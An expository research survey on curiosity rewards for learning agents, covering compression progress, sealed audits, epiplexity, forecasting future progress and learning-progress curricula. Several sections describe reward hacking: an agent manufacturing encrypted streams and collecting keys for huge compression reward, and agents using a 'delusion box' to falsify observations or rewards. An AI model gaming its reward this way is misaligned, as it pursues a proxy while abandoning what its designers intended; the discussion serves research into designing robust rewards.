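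A fixed audit may also discourage steps that help only later. Graves and colleagues tested an early version of the idea, which rewarded the fall in loss on fresh examples from the final task. They found that the measurements tended to be noisy, and pointed out that a network often can't improve on a hard task until it has practised easier ones. For ordinarily trained networks, the most consistent signal was the fall in loss on the examples just practised, despite that signal's known bias towards noise. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) similarly warns that language-model agents may miss better solutions if their reward depends only on outcome metrics. It recommends a separate scheduler for exploration, with the audit measuring whether the exploration helped.

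The designer could also add questions to the audit without removing old ones. Replacing old questions would bring back the problem from the circle and hallway example, because the agent could forget whatever the audit had dropped. If the designer keeps every question and totals the loss over all of them, temporary gains and losses on each question still cancel after it is added, so the agent earns exactly its net improvement on that question since then. This works only if the agent can't influence or predict the additions. Otherwise it could perform badly on a question before it enters the audit and earn a reward for recovering afterwards.

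## Encrypted and pseudorandom data

Schmidhuber's compression-progress reward counts bits saved anywhere in the agent's history, so an agent can earn reward by manufacturing its own data. In 2009 Steve Rayhawk and Eliezer Yudkowsky each described a way to exploit this. An agent could record data that looks random, then obtain the key that makes it compressible, and receive a huge reward for a worthless discovery. An agent scored on a sealed audit gains nothing by manufacturing its own data.

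### Rayhawk's seed and Yudkowsky's device

Rayhawk's version reached print through Moshe Looks, an engineer at Google. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, presents it as a thought experiment:

1. A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits.
2. The agent records the sequence. It can't find the pattern, so storing the sequence takes about 2ⁿ bits.
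3. The agent looks up the seed, which was unknown but within reach.
4. It replaces the sequence with the seed and a short program for the generator, which together take about n bits.

The saving can be made arbitrarily large by increasing n, yet most people would find the exercise very dull. This was Looks's objection to Schmidhuber's claim that compression progress explains what people find interesting.

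Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected to compression as a goal for machines. He recalls the exchange in *AI Alignment*, an abridged transcript of his 2016 Stanford talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, he says, Schmidhuber proposed giving an AI the goal of compressing its environmental data better, since science and art both do this. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the AI would score far higher by building a device that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. Once the key was revealed, a long stream that had looked random would shrink to the description of an unbroken run of 1s. The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that covered Schmidhuber's talk live, reports his examples of a dark room, music and caricatures but doesn't mention the exchange.

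Rayhawk's agent finds an existing seed, while Yudkowsky's builds a machine that can supply seeds on demand. Yudkowsky uses the case to illustrate a general difficulty with choosing goals for an AI. When people imagine how a machine would maximise something, they tend to think of outcomes they like, such as science and art. The machine searches a larger set of options, and the one that scores highest on its goal may be something nobody considered.

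### The reward for one key

Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the stream has 2²⁰ (1,048,576), about the size of a small photograph. Without the seed, the agent can't predict any bit better than chance, so storing the stream takes all 1,048,576 bits. With the seed, it needs only 256 bits plus the generator's program. If that program takes 5,000 bits, learning the seed saves 1,043,320 bits. The agent then keeps the program, so learning the seed of a second stream of the same length saves 1,048,320 bits. For comparison, discovering the bent coin's bias after a thousand flips saved 526 bits.

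No real discovery could save much more than the key does on the same amount of data. A compressor can always store data unchanged, so it never needs much more than one bit for each bit it receives, and it can't later save more bits than it used. The key saves over 99.9% of that maximum. The agent's rate of reward is then limited mainly by how fast it can take in data.

The objection requires a stream that the agent can't compress without the key. Generators that are secure against every polynomial-time observer are conjectured to exist, but a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. The objection only needs a generator that the particular agent watching the stream can't break. If the agent did break it, it would get the compression saving early and would have learned some cryptography.

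### Three ways to count the cost

The size of the reward depends on how the agent measures the cost of a description, and Looks works through three cases.

If only the program's length counts, an agent without the key can compress the stream almost as well as one with it. A short program can try every key until one reproduces the first 256 or so bits of the stream, then use that key to print the rest. This program has to contain those first bits, so it is about as long as one that contains the key. The search would take impractically long, but this measure ignores running time.

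Schmidhuber suggested adding the logarithm of the running time to the length. Testing every n-bit seed takes about n · 2ⁿ steps, and the logarithm of that is n + log₂ n. Looks concludes that the key saves at most about log₂ n bits, which is 8 bits for a 256-bit seed. But this figure assumes a stream of 2ⁿ bits. Printing a stream that long takes about 2ⁿ steps even with the seed in hand, so the two descriptions differ little in running time. For a 256-bit seed, no computer could store such a stream. With a shorter stream of 2ᵐ bits, knowing the seed avoids most of the work, and the saving is roughly

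n + log₂ n − m

For the million-bit stream, this gives 256 + 8 − 20 = 244 bits.

In the third case, the agent has too little time to run the search. At a billion billion steps per second, the search would take about 10⁵⁴ years. The table compares the three measures, leaving out the generator's program.

| What counts as cost | Without the key | With the key | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | 256 | 256 | About 0 |
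| Length plus log₂ of running time | 256 + 264 = 520 | 256 + 20 = 276 | 244 |
| Length, using only programs the agent can run | 1,048,576 | 256 | 1,048,320 |

Compression progress was designed for agents of the third kind. The second measure may not help them much either. A real agent rewards itself for descriptions it has found, and it could never test the search program by running it. Unless it trusted the program anyway, its best description before the key arrived would still be the raw stream, so the key would still save about a million bits.

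### Whether the trick wears off

Looks thanks both Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for discussions, so Schmidhuber probably knew of the objection by 2010. His 2008 paper already suggests one possible answer, that the agent would get bored. He expects a curious agent to lose interest in data it can already compress, data that seems likely to stay incompressible, and data that would take more effort to compress than other data would.

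An encrypted stream without a key would soon become boring for the second reason. None of the three reasons applies to a device that publishes its keys. Each new stream is incompressible when it arrives, the agent has good reason to expect a key, and an ordinary computer can decrypt a million bits in well under a hundredth of a second. Understanding the device doesn't help the agent predict the next stream, because the next key is random too. The hundredth key therefore gives the agent as much reward as the second, whereas a door mechanism gives none once the agent has mastered it.

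More recent work on interestingness makes the key look even more attractive. Herrmann and Schmidhuber distinguish new data that is random relative to what the agent has stored, data with regularities of its own, and data that makes the stored data shorter to describe. They consider the last kind the most interesting. A key is a clear example, since its 256 patternless bits shorten the description of a million other bits. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also suggest that an experienced agent could learn which kinds of content tend to be worth studying further. An agent with an encryption device would learn that its own ciphertext always is. The main text of their paper doesn't discuss encrypted data.

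A programmer could still reduce the reward for a source each time the agent uses it, regardless of how many bits the agent saves. This would limit the reward from the device, but also from a telescope or a library, which keep supplying new things to learn.

### Weighting the data

Looks proposes a different fix, which he calls weighted compression progress. Each kind of data gets a weight in advance, and the agent's reward is the number of bits saved multiplied by that weight. Pseudorandom sequences would get a weight of zero, and books or pictures of human faces would get a positive one. Looks concedes that this is less elegant than the original theory, but he thinks it describes people better. People care about faces and relationships before they know how to compress them, and he argues that even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they grow out of bodily experience.

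Evolution may have supplied the weights for humans, but a machine's designer would have to judge the importance of data that nobody has understood yet. An agent that gave no weight to unfamiliar radio signals, for instance, would have no reason to find out what produced them.

Encryption also makes it hard to classify data. Suppose the device encrypts a novel that the agent has already read. If the weight depends on how the data looks on arrival, the agent gets no reward for the ciphertext. But it would get none for an intercepted military message either, so it would have no incentive to decipher it. If the weight depends on the decrypted content, the agent can encrypt the same novel with a new key each day and get the full reward every time. To prevent this, the designer would have to set the novel's weight to zero once the agent knew it. That requires keeping track of what the agent knows,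 which the compressor was supposed to do.

### Scoring on data the agent did not make

Measuring progress on fresh observations doesn't solve the problem if they come from the device. Suppose the device reveals the key halfway through a stream. The agent's error on the second half drops from 1 bit per symbol to zero, which is a real improvement on data it has never seen. When the device switches to a new key, the error returns to 1 bit and the agent can repeat the process. A reward that compares the old and new models on the same observation would credit each drop without penalising the return, because the return comes from a change in the data and not from forgetting.

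A sealed audit changes this because the agent can't add its own streams to it, and knowing yesterday's key only helps predict yesterday's stream.

The outcome is different if the audit contains an encrypted stream. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026), the source of the audit theorem, caps the total reward at the model's initial loss minus the entropy of the data. The only real randomness in an encrypted stream is in the 256-bit seed, so the cap permits a reward of nearly a million bits once the agent finds the key. The agent can earn this only once per stream, since new keys don't decrypt old data. A fixed audit therefore prevents the agent from collecting such rewards endlessly, and the designer can eliminate them by leaving encrypted streams out.

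### Agents that control their own inputs

The encryption device lets an agent arrange what it will observe. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study an extreme version in which the agent can rewrite its observations directly. They place a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's senses. With each action, the agent also sends the box a program, which the box runs on the incoming observation before passing on the result. At first, the box leaves observations unchanged.

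The agents in this analysis are idealised. Each one considers every computable environment that fits its history and plans ahead perfectly, which no real computer could do. They differ in what they try to maximise:

- **Reward.** This agent programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent expects an average of r without the box, it will start doing so at the latest when it assigns the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5, that is two-thirds.
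- **A goal defined by observations.** This agent has the box display the observations that count as success, once that is quicker than achieving the goal.
- **Correct predictions.** This agent has the box display something easy to predict, and so blinds itself to the world.
- **Knowledge.** This agent tries to rule out as many candidate environments as possible. Ring and Orseau argue that it won't use the box constantly, because the output of a program it wrote itself can't help it distinguish between the environments outside.

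They present these results as arguments, not full theorems. The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

This first knowledge-seeking agent chooses actions that maximise the entropy of its observations. That works in a deterministic world, where every surprise rules out some candidate environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that in a random world, noise distracts the agent from telling environments apart. The agent therefore has its own version of the noisy-TV problem.

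*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaced entropy with expected information gain. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) defines this gain over a mixture of all the environments the agent considers. The two measures are the same if every candidate environment is deterministic. Orseau and colleagues prove that, in random environments, the new agent doesn't treat noise as information and avoids traps it could never leave. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. In their toy experiments, the agent behaved as expected.

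Such an agent would learn little from a key. With unlimited computing power, it could identify the seed from the first few hundred bits of the stream, so the later announcement would add nothing. Each new key could provide at most 256 bits of information, because the agent was uncertain about only those bits. If it had already concluded that the device draws its keys at random, a new key would provide almost no information, like another toss of a familiar coin. This is Looks's first case again, where unlimited computation removes the problem. But an approximation that runs on a real computer can't recover the seed from the stream, so the reward it gives for a key depends on how it approximates the agent's beliefs.

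*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends another way to deal with the delusion box. ("Wireheading" means stimulating one's own reward directly, as rats did in experiments with electrodes in their brains.) The agent calculates utility from its model of the environment, not from its observations, so falsifying the observations no longer increases its utility. This requires an accurate model, because an agent with a wrong model can come to harm even without wireheading, as a person might by mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

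Neither remedy fits the encryption device well. The device is real, the agent observes it correctly, and the stored history does get shorter. An agent that values saving bits could have an accurate model of the world and still spend all its time collecting keys.

### What experiments have tested

Experiments with noisy televisions don't test this objection. The eight families of distracting puzzles in Mittal and Gupta's study had independent random outputs, with no key for the model to discover. Computers usually produce such noise with pseudorandom generators, so most of these experiments probably had a seed, but the agents never saw it. An agent that learns to ignore such noise might still respond to a source that looks like noise at first and then becomes predictable.

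It is unclear whether anyone has trained a curious agent on encrypted streams with keys that appear later. A useful experiment would let the agent choose between a learnable source, true noise, and an encryption device that keeps changing its key. It would measure how the agent divides its time and whether it spends less time on the device as training continues.

The world model would also have to be able to use the key. A neural network that only predicts the next frame would have to learn the cipher from examples, and if it failed, the device's entire output would remain noise to it. Agents like those in the Atari and maze experiments may be too weak to decrypt the stream, which would protect them from the trick. An agent that can write and run code could decrypt it with a standard library, so the problem could appear as agents become more capable.

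### Whether curiosity would protect people

Some people hope that curiosity would make a powerful AI safe. When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he argued that a maximally curious AI would be on humanity's side, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. Schmidhuber has similarly suggested that advanced AIs will be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation, at least until they understand them. That qualification matters because, under his theory, the reward for studying something ends when the compressor stops improving.

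Even while an AI finds people interesting, that interest gives them little protection. Biologists find mice interesting, so they breed, confine and dissect them. An AI rewarded for compression progress would have no reason to prefer people who were happy or free, unless that made them supply more learnable data. People would also have to compete with every other source of reward. Watching them for an hour yields savings only on regularities the AI hasn't yet learned, while Yudkowsky's device yields savings on nearly every bit the AI takes in during the same time. Musk did not tie his argument to a particular formula, and an AI that shared human judgements about what is interesting might not care about encryption keys. The argument would then depend on whether its designers had succeeded in giving it those judgements.

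## Measuring and forecasting learnable structure

Compression progress measures how many bits an agent saves when encoding its data, not how many bits it had to learn to save them. For example, an agent that learns a 256-bit encryption key can save a million bits. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed measuring what is learned with epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data.

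Measuring epiplexity requires training a model first, and an agent also receives the rewards discussed so far only after learning. In May 2026, Herrmann and Schmidhuber asked whether an agent could forecast its progress before using the compute.

### Separating structure from randomness

Epiplexity starts from the two-part code of minimum description length. Finzi and colleagues allow only programs that can generate a dataset, or calculate the probability of a given one, within a time limit T. If X is the whole dataset, treated as a random draw from some source, then

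P* = the program P that minimises |P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

epiplexity S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy H_T(X) = average of log₂ 1/P*(X)

where |P| is the program's length in bits. For a thousand flips of the bent coin, epiplexity is about 5 bits for the bias plus a short fixed program, and time-bounded entropy is 469 bits. A thousand flips of a fair coin have 1,000 bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

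Minimum description length is a method for selecting a model for a given dataset. Finzi and colleagues instead fix the learner's computing budget and use the score to compare datasets.

| Data | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive code | Low | Low |
| Photographs with shuffled pixels | Low | High |
| Configuration files full of random keys | Low | High |
| Pseudorandom output of n bits | Close to a constant | Almost n bits |
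| Web text | High | Much higher still |

The values in the row for pseudorandom output follow from a theorem. For any polynomial time limit, the output's time-bounded entropy is within about 2 bits of its full length, and its epiplexity barely exceeds a constant. By contrast, a million-bit stream generated from a 256-bit seed has only 256 bits of Shannon entropy, because only the seed is random.

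The theorem applies to a randomly drawn seed. For a single stream with a fixed seed, the definition selects a program with the seed written into it, even if no learner could find it. The practical estimates avoid this problem because they use trained networks. An agent rewarded for growth in its own model would also earn far less from an encryption device, about 256 bits per key instead of a million.

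Much less is proved about data with a lot of structure. Finzi and colleagues show that, if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse), the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This lower bound grows very slowly, and the proof doesn't construct an example. The evidence that real data contains much more structure comes from measurements.

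### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

No one can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. Their quick estimate is the area under the training-loss curve above the final loss:

epiplexity ≈ sum over training tokens of (loss when the model first met the token − loss of the final model on it)

Blier and Ollivier interpreted this quantity as the information in a network's weights. Suppose the loss on some text falls in a straight line from 5 to 3 bits per token over a million tokens, then stays there. The area between the curve and its final level is a triangle of a million bits. On repetitive code, the loss might fall from 5 bits to zero within a thousand tokens, for an area of 2,500 bits. On static, the loss stays at 8 bits throughout, so the area is zero.

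The estimate isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference need not be an upper bound. The argument behind it also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit.

A slower method, called requential coding, gives an actual code for the network:

1. A teacher network trains on the real data.
2. At each step, the teacher generates an example, and a student network trains on it.
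3. The sender transmits each example to a receiver who has an identical copy of the student. This takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence from the teacher's predictions to the student's.
4. The receiver trains its copy on the same examples and ends up with the same student, without ever having the teacher.

The estimate is the sum of these divergences. If the teacher has learned that the bent coin lands heads nine times in ten and the student still predicts even odds, transmitting a flip takes 0.53 bits. Once the student has learned the bias, transmitting a flip takes almost no bits, although the outcome is still random. The method therefore counts what the student has yet to learn and leaves out noise.

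For each estimate, the researchers vary the network's size and the amount of training to find the shortest total code that fits the compute budget, which covers both training the network and running it on the data. The quick estimate is usually several times higher than the teacher-student one, but the two mostly rank similar datasets in the same order.

Finzi and colleagues say the teacher-student method is 2 to 10 times slower than ordinary training. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports that it takes 2.33 times the arithmetic and twice the memory when teacher and student have the same design. A curious agent would need a score for each new batch of experience, and according to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither estimate of learnable structure naturally provides one with little enough computation for the agent to train on it directly.

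### Simple rules that produce structure

Classical information theory implies that a fixed computation can't add information to its input. Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to test whether this holds for epiplexity. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

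Networks received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The test data for each rule contained 100 million tokens.

| Rule | Behaviour | Training loss | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Quickly reaches its floor | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Makes no progress | None | Maximal |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Keeps falling with more compute | High | Medium |

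The three generating programs are almost identical and take the same number of steps, so neither a program's length nor its running time indicates how much a learner can get from its output.

A learner may also need more knowledge than the process that made the data. In another experiment, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. Unlike the program that made the data, the network had to guess the hidden cells. Its loss settled at one bit per hidden cell, the theoretical minimum. The compute it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if it were trying every combination and discarding those that didn't fit. Epiplexity also rose as the researchers hid more cells.

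More compute can also reduce the measured structure. On a 64-step version of rule 54, some networks predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row. The direct approach worked better with little compute. Its epiplexity rose as the budget grew, probably because the networks were learning how recurring patterns move and collide. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step approach suddenly became better, and epiplexity fell sharply because a program that simulates the rule is much shorter than one that catalogues patterns.

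Finzi and colleagues see chess in the same way. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes, but AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, stores what it learned in tens of millions of parameters. With unlimited compute, a short program that searches every line of play would make those parameters unnecessary. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) argues similarly that a simulated market crash can teach a risk model a great deal, but that a learner that already has the simulator's code may have no structure left to learn from the data.

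Finzi and colleagues expect such collapses to be rare with natural data at realistic compute budgets. An agent that measured its own curiosity this way would still need to repeat the measurement as its computing power grew.

### Changing the order of the data

In Shannon's theory, the total information in two facts doesn't depend on the order in which someone learns them, but for a learner with limited compute it can. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the result of eight steps of rule 30, a cellular automaton, from the starting row, and to predict the starting row from the result. The networks reached the theoretical minimum loss when predicting the result but stayed above it when predicting the starting row.

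They then trained models of 1 million to 160 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens of chess games from Lichess. One version of the data listed a game's moves and then the final board. The other gave the final board first, so the model had to infer which moves could have led to it. With enough compute, the board-first version had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. With little compute, the two versions scored the same.

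To test whether the extra structure was useful, the researchers took the 10-million-parameter models trained on each version and trained them further on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two models did equally well on chess puzzles rated above 2000. The board-first model was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead, a task that involved sorting positions into nine classes. A curriculum that selected data for low prediction error would have rejected the board-first data because its training loss was higher, even though it produced the better model for this task.

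Familiarity with the format may also explain some of the difference. The judging task gives the model a board and asks for an answer, which is close to the board-first format. The puzzles consist of move sequences, as in the moves-first data, and the board-first model had no advantage on them. A fairer test would compare several orderings that all begin with the board.

### Text, images and choosing training data

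Finzi and colleagues also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, although the images contained the most information overall. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, mostly the exact values of individual pixels.

For larger datasets, they combined the quick estimate with published scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. With unlimited compute, the estimate approaches

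S = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

where D is the number of tokens in the dataset, β describes how quickly more data lowers the loss, and D₀ is a constant for the type of data. The result is in natural units and becomes bits when divided by 0.693. Inserting the study's constants for a trillion tokens gives these limits:

| Data | Structure, in billions of bits | Share of all information |
|---|---|---|
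| Text | 90 | 3.3% |
| Images, as a 32×32 grid of patch codes | 14 | 0.29% |
| Video, as patch codes | 7.5 | 0.45% |
| Images, as 32×32 pixels | 5.0 | 0.15% |

The limit for text is about 11 gigabytes. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the difference helps explain why models trained on text transfer to many other tasks. But the ranking depends partly on how the data is divided into tokens. Describing an image by codes for whole patches instead of pixels nearly triples the structure per token, probably because the model can then concentrate on what the image shows.

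Work on choosing training data also provides some evidence. An algorithm called Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO) favours the parts of a text collection on which a model's loss is falling fastest, which is a form of learning progress. When its designers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens from a text collection called the Pile, ADO did better than ordinary sampling on seven tasks and on two other text collections. Finzi and colleagues analysed the training runs and found that ADO had also chosen data with higher epiplexity, although it was not designed to. This is a single comparison, and *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports that the Pile has a serious limitation as a test of such methods and recommends a more balanced collection.

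### Structure that may not be useful

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is relevant to any task. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) constructs a case in which a practical score of this kind fails to explain how well models do on a specific new task. The counterexample applies to the score, not the formal definition, and more structure may still often go with better transfer.

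Epiplexity separates learnable data from static and pseudorandom data, but it counts trivia the same way as reusable knowledge. If a model memorises the 100 random digits on a wall, the quick estimate includes at least 332 bits of structure for them, just as it would for 332 bits of knowledge about doors.

### Predicting the next discovery

An agent has to decide what to study before it can measure how much structure it will learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as expected future compression progress. An agent could try to learn to forecast this progress from experience, but they point out several difficulties. What counts as interesting changes as the agent learns. A single training example for the forecaster may require an entire training run. When a model improves after many batches of data, it is hard to tell which batches helped.

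They look instead for a general rule that relates past progress to future progress. Let x be the agent's compressed history followed by a new object, and let K^r(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x within r steps. With very little time, the shortest program just contains x and prints it. With more time, shorter programs can finish, so the curve of K^r(x) against r falls in steps until it reaches the Kolmogorov complexity of x. They want to know whether the curve so far helps predict another drop.

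They answer it with a second curve that has model size in place of running time. A model here is a set of strings that includes x. A complete description of x needs enough bits to specify the set and enough to pick x out of it. Adding one bit to the model can always halve the set, for instance by recording one more digit of x. That saves nothing overall, because the agent is only memorising x. A drop occurs when a larger model saves more bits in picking out x than it adds, which shortens the total description.

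Suppose the agent has examined models of up to t bits, and the last drop came at m̂ bits. The stagnation length is t − m̂. The proof then counts strings:

1. About 2^(k−m) strings share a curve whose last drop is at model size m and whose shortest description is k bits. They have the same structure and differ only in their k − m bits of noise.
2. If the last drop has already happened, about 2^(k̂−m̂) strings fit the observations, where k̂ is the length of the shortest description found so far.
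3. If another drop is still to come, its model will take up at least t bits, which leaves less room for noise. Only about 2^(k̂−t) strings fit.

Dividing 2^(k̂−t) by 2^(k̂−m̂) gives

chance of a further drop ≈ 2^−(t − m̂)

Each extra bit of model size without a drop halves the chance of another one. If there is another drop, it has a 50% chance of coming within the next bit and a 97% chance of coming within the next five.

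### Three assumptions about the world

The calculation depends on which strings the agent is likely to meet. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three prior distributions:

- The length prior treats all strings of the same length as equally likely, as if coin tosses had produced them directly. If another drop comes, it saves only about 2 bits on average.
- The algorithmic prior assumes that coin tosses produced a program and that the program produced the string, so strings with short descriptions are more likely. If another drop comes, the description shrinks on average by half of the gap between its current length and t.
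- The speed prior also penalises programs that run for a long time. Under this prior, the expected future progress is practically zero, because a description that takes so long to find is very unlikely to be the true source of the string.

The simple rule gives an object with a stagnation length of 2 a 25% chance, and an object with a stagnation length of 10 a 0.1% chance. The table uses the fuller counts from the proofs, with 20 bits between the current description length and t.

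| | Stagnation length 2 | Stagnation length 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Length prior, chance of a further drop | 33% | 0.2% |
| Length prior, expected saving | 0.67 bits | 0.004 bits |
| Algorithmic prior, chance of a further drop | 90% | 3.6% |
| Algorithmic prior, expected saving | 9 bits | 0.36 bits |

An agent should therefore study the first object under either prior. But the choice of prior strongly affects whether the second object is worth studying, because its expected saving is about 90 times higher under the algorithmic prior.

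These figures leave out a correction that the proofs don't specify, which can multiply the odds by some fixed power of the object's length. For a million-bit object, even the first power is a factor of a million, while the simple rule separates the two objects by a factor of only 256. The theorem is therefore informative only when the stagnation length is much larger than the logarithm of the object's length, which is about 20 for a million bits. It can't rank these two objects unless they are very short.

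### Tests on every short program

Herrmann and Schmidhuber tested the rule on three simple systems that can in principle carry out any computation. In each, they ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps.

| System | How it works | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag | Repeatedly reads a string's first symbol, deletes the first two and appends symbols according to a rule | About 120 million |
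| Rule 110 | A cellular automaton on a ring of 512 cells, with the starting pattern as the program | About 34 million |
| Brainfuck | A tiny programming language, here with seven instructions and programs of up to 11 | About 2.3 billion |

Many outputs each came from several programs, some short and slow and others long and fast. For each of these outputs, the researchers could plot the actual curve of the shortest program's length against the running time allowed. They then measured how much further the length fell after different numbers of steps without a drop.

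In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank as stagnation lengthened, and it was higher under the algorithmic prior than under the length prior. Under the speed prior, it was higher than the theory predicts. With rule 110, the speed prior gave results close to the algorithmic prior's because no program in that system finishes very quickly.

The tests show that the rule isn't confined to impossibly long running times, but they involve very small objects. An 11-instruction Brainfuck program contains about 31 bits, so no drop can save more than that. The time limit may also exaggerate the trend. If an output has gone 90,000 steps without progress, the experiment can detect another drop only in the remaining 10,000. This effect could be small, since most short programs either stop early or run forever, but a longer limit would be a useful check.

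### Long waits and deep regularities

The theorem measures stagnation in bits of model size, so it can't be used to calculate how many hours an agent should wait before giving up. Converting bits to time uses the Busy Beaver function, the largest number of steps a halping program of a given length can run. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. In the best-known version, which counts a machine's internal states instead of program bits, the first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. One more unit of stagnation can therefore mean an enormous increase in running time. Herrmann and Schmidhuber use the function because it makes their result independent of any particular computer, but they acknowledge that most of these running times are physically impossible.

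The rule also works against regularities that appear only after a long wait, since an agent that always abandoned stagnant problems would miss them. Every valid curve shape belongs to some string, including curves that stay flat for a very long time and then fall steeply. Such strings are rare under the priors considered but may be more common in an agent's actual environment. The networks trained on rule 54 learned the short solution only after their compute passed a threshold, and Blad and colleagues based their criticism of error-based rewards on plateaus of this kind.

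Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect a longer memory to help in some domains. Weather, living things and fractals seem to offer new regularities at every scale, so a long record of discoveries should suggest that more will follow, even after a pause. Nobody has yet defined a prior that favours such objects. An agent could also choose a prior based on an object's content, for example by expecting more late progress from a mathematical proof than from a noisy recording. In their January 2026 position paper, they warn that artificial data might mislead such an agent by giving some quick progress and then none.

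### Recent progress or large progress

In the theory, the time since the last drop matters far more than the size or number of earlier drops. Practical methods usually go by size. The robot dog's algorithm, for example, favoured the region with the largest recent fall in error. If one task saved 1,000 bits an hour ago and another saved 30 bits a minute ago, an agent that adds up the last two hours of progress would choose the first, while one that follows the recency rule would choose the second.

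The recency rule needs a minimum size for a drop. Otherwise, a chance fluctuation of a fraction of a bit would make static look promising again. The theory counts only drops much larger than the logarithm of the data's length, which means well over 20 bits for a million-bit history. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore suggest that agents track how recently they made substantial progress, but they didn't test this against a method based on size.

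Neural networks often learn too smoothly for the rule to apply. Under the scaling law for text, each doubling of the training data removes about 18% of the loss that more data can remove. There is always a recent improvement, so recency can't distinguish two collections of text. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* uses the size and shape of the improvement instead. Its selection method, EpiSelect, fits a scaling law to the loss on each kind of text, predicts how much epiplexity more of that text would add, and chooses training batches to maximise the total. The paper reports that EpiSelect outperforms earlier selection methods. The forecast depends on the loss continuing to follow a smooth curve, so it would also miss a sudden discovery after a plateau.

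## Choosing and generating training tasks

A language model's loss on a large collection of text falls so smoothly that a fitted curve can forecast it. Progress on a task such as opening a door or mining iron is harder to measure because each attempt either succeeds or fails. Methods for choosing tasks usually track how often the agent succeeds at each one and give more practice to tasks where the success rate is changing.

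### Paying for changes in success rate

A common way to divide the practice is a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options, like a gambler choosing between slot machines, and learns which pay best. Here each option is a task, and the payment is recent progress on it. The algorithm in *Control What You Can* (2019) keeps a value Q for each task and updates it after an attempt:

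Q ← Q + α(payment − Q)

where α sets how quickly old payments fade. It then picks tasks in proportion to their values. If three tasks have values of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, the first gets 75% of the practice. Once the agent masters that task, the payments stop, its value fades and the practice moves elsewhere.

Such a schedule can replace a hand-made one. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), an agent in the video game Minecraft had to cross four rooms separated by walls and lava. It made no progress when it practised only that task. With an automatic schedule over five tasks of increasing difficulty, it did about as well as with a hand-made schedule.

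Many of these methods measure absolute learning progress (ALP):

ALP(g) = | C_t(g) − C_{t−N}(g) |

where C_t(g) is the agent's current success rate on goal g and C_{t−N}(g) is its success rate N steps earlier. The absolute value makes the algorithm return to forgotten skills. If success at opening doors falls from 90% to 40%, doors have an ALP of 0.5 and get more practice. Signed progress would be −0.5, and the algorithm would avoid doors just when the agent needed to review them.

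However, ALP also rewards forgetting, so the guarantee Mittal and Gupta proved for signed rewards does not cover it. This matters less when ALP only sets the task schedule, because the learner still maximises task success and gains nothing by forgetting.

ALP also rewards random changes in success rate. Suppose an agent plays a game that it wins half the time by pure chance. If the algorithm compares two batches of 20 attempts, their success rates will differ by about 0.13 on average, although there is nothing to learn. Batches of 200 attempts reduce the average difference to 0.04, but the algorithm then takes longer to detect real progress.

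### A robot arm and a Minecraft player

*Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) used absolute learning progress (ALP) to let robots choose their own goals. Oudeyer's earlier robot dog had chosen movements according to how fast its prediction errors were falling. A robot that explores this way can spend a long time learning ten ways to push a ball forward, when learning to push it in ten directions would be more useful. The new method picks an outcome, such as a point for the robot's hand to reach, and records how close the robot gets. It divides the possible goals into regions and calculates each region's ALP from the latest attempts. About 70% of the time, it picks a region with probability proportional to its ALP, and most of the remaining goals are random.

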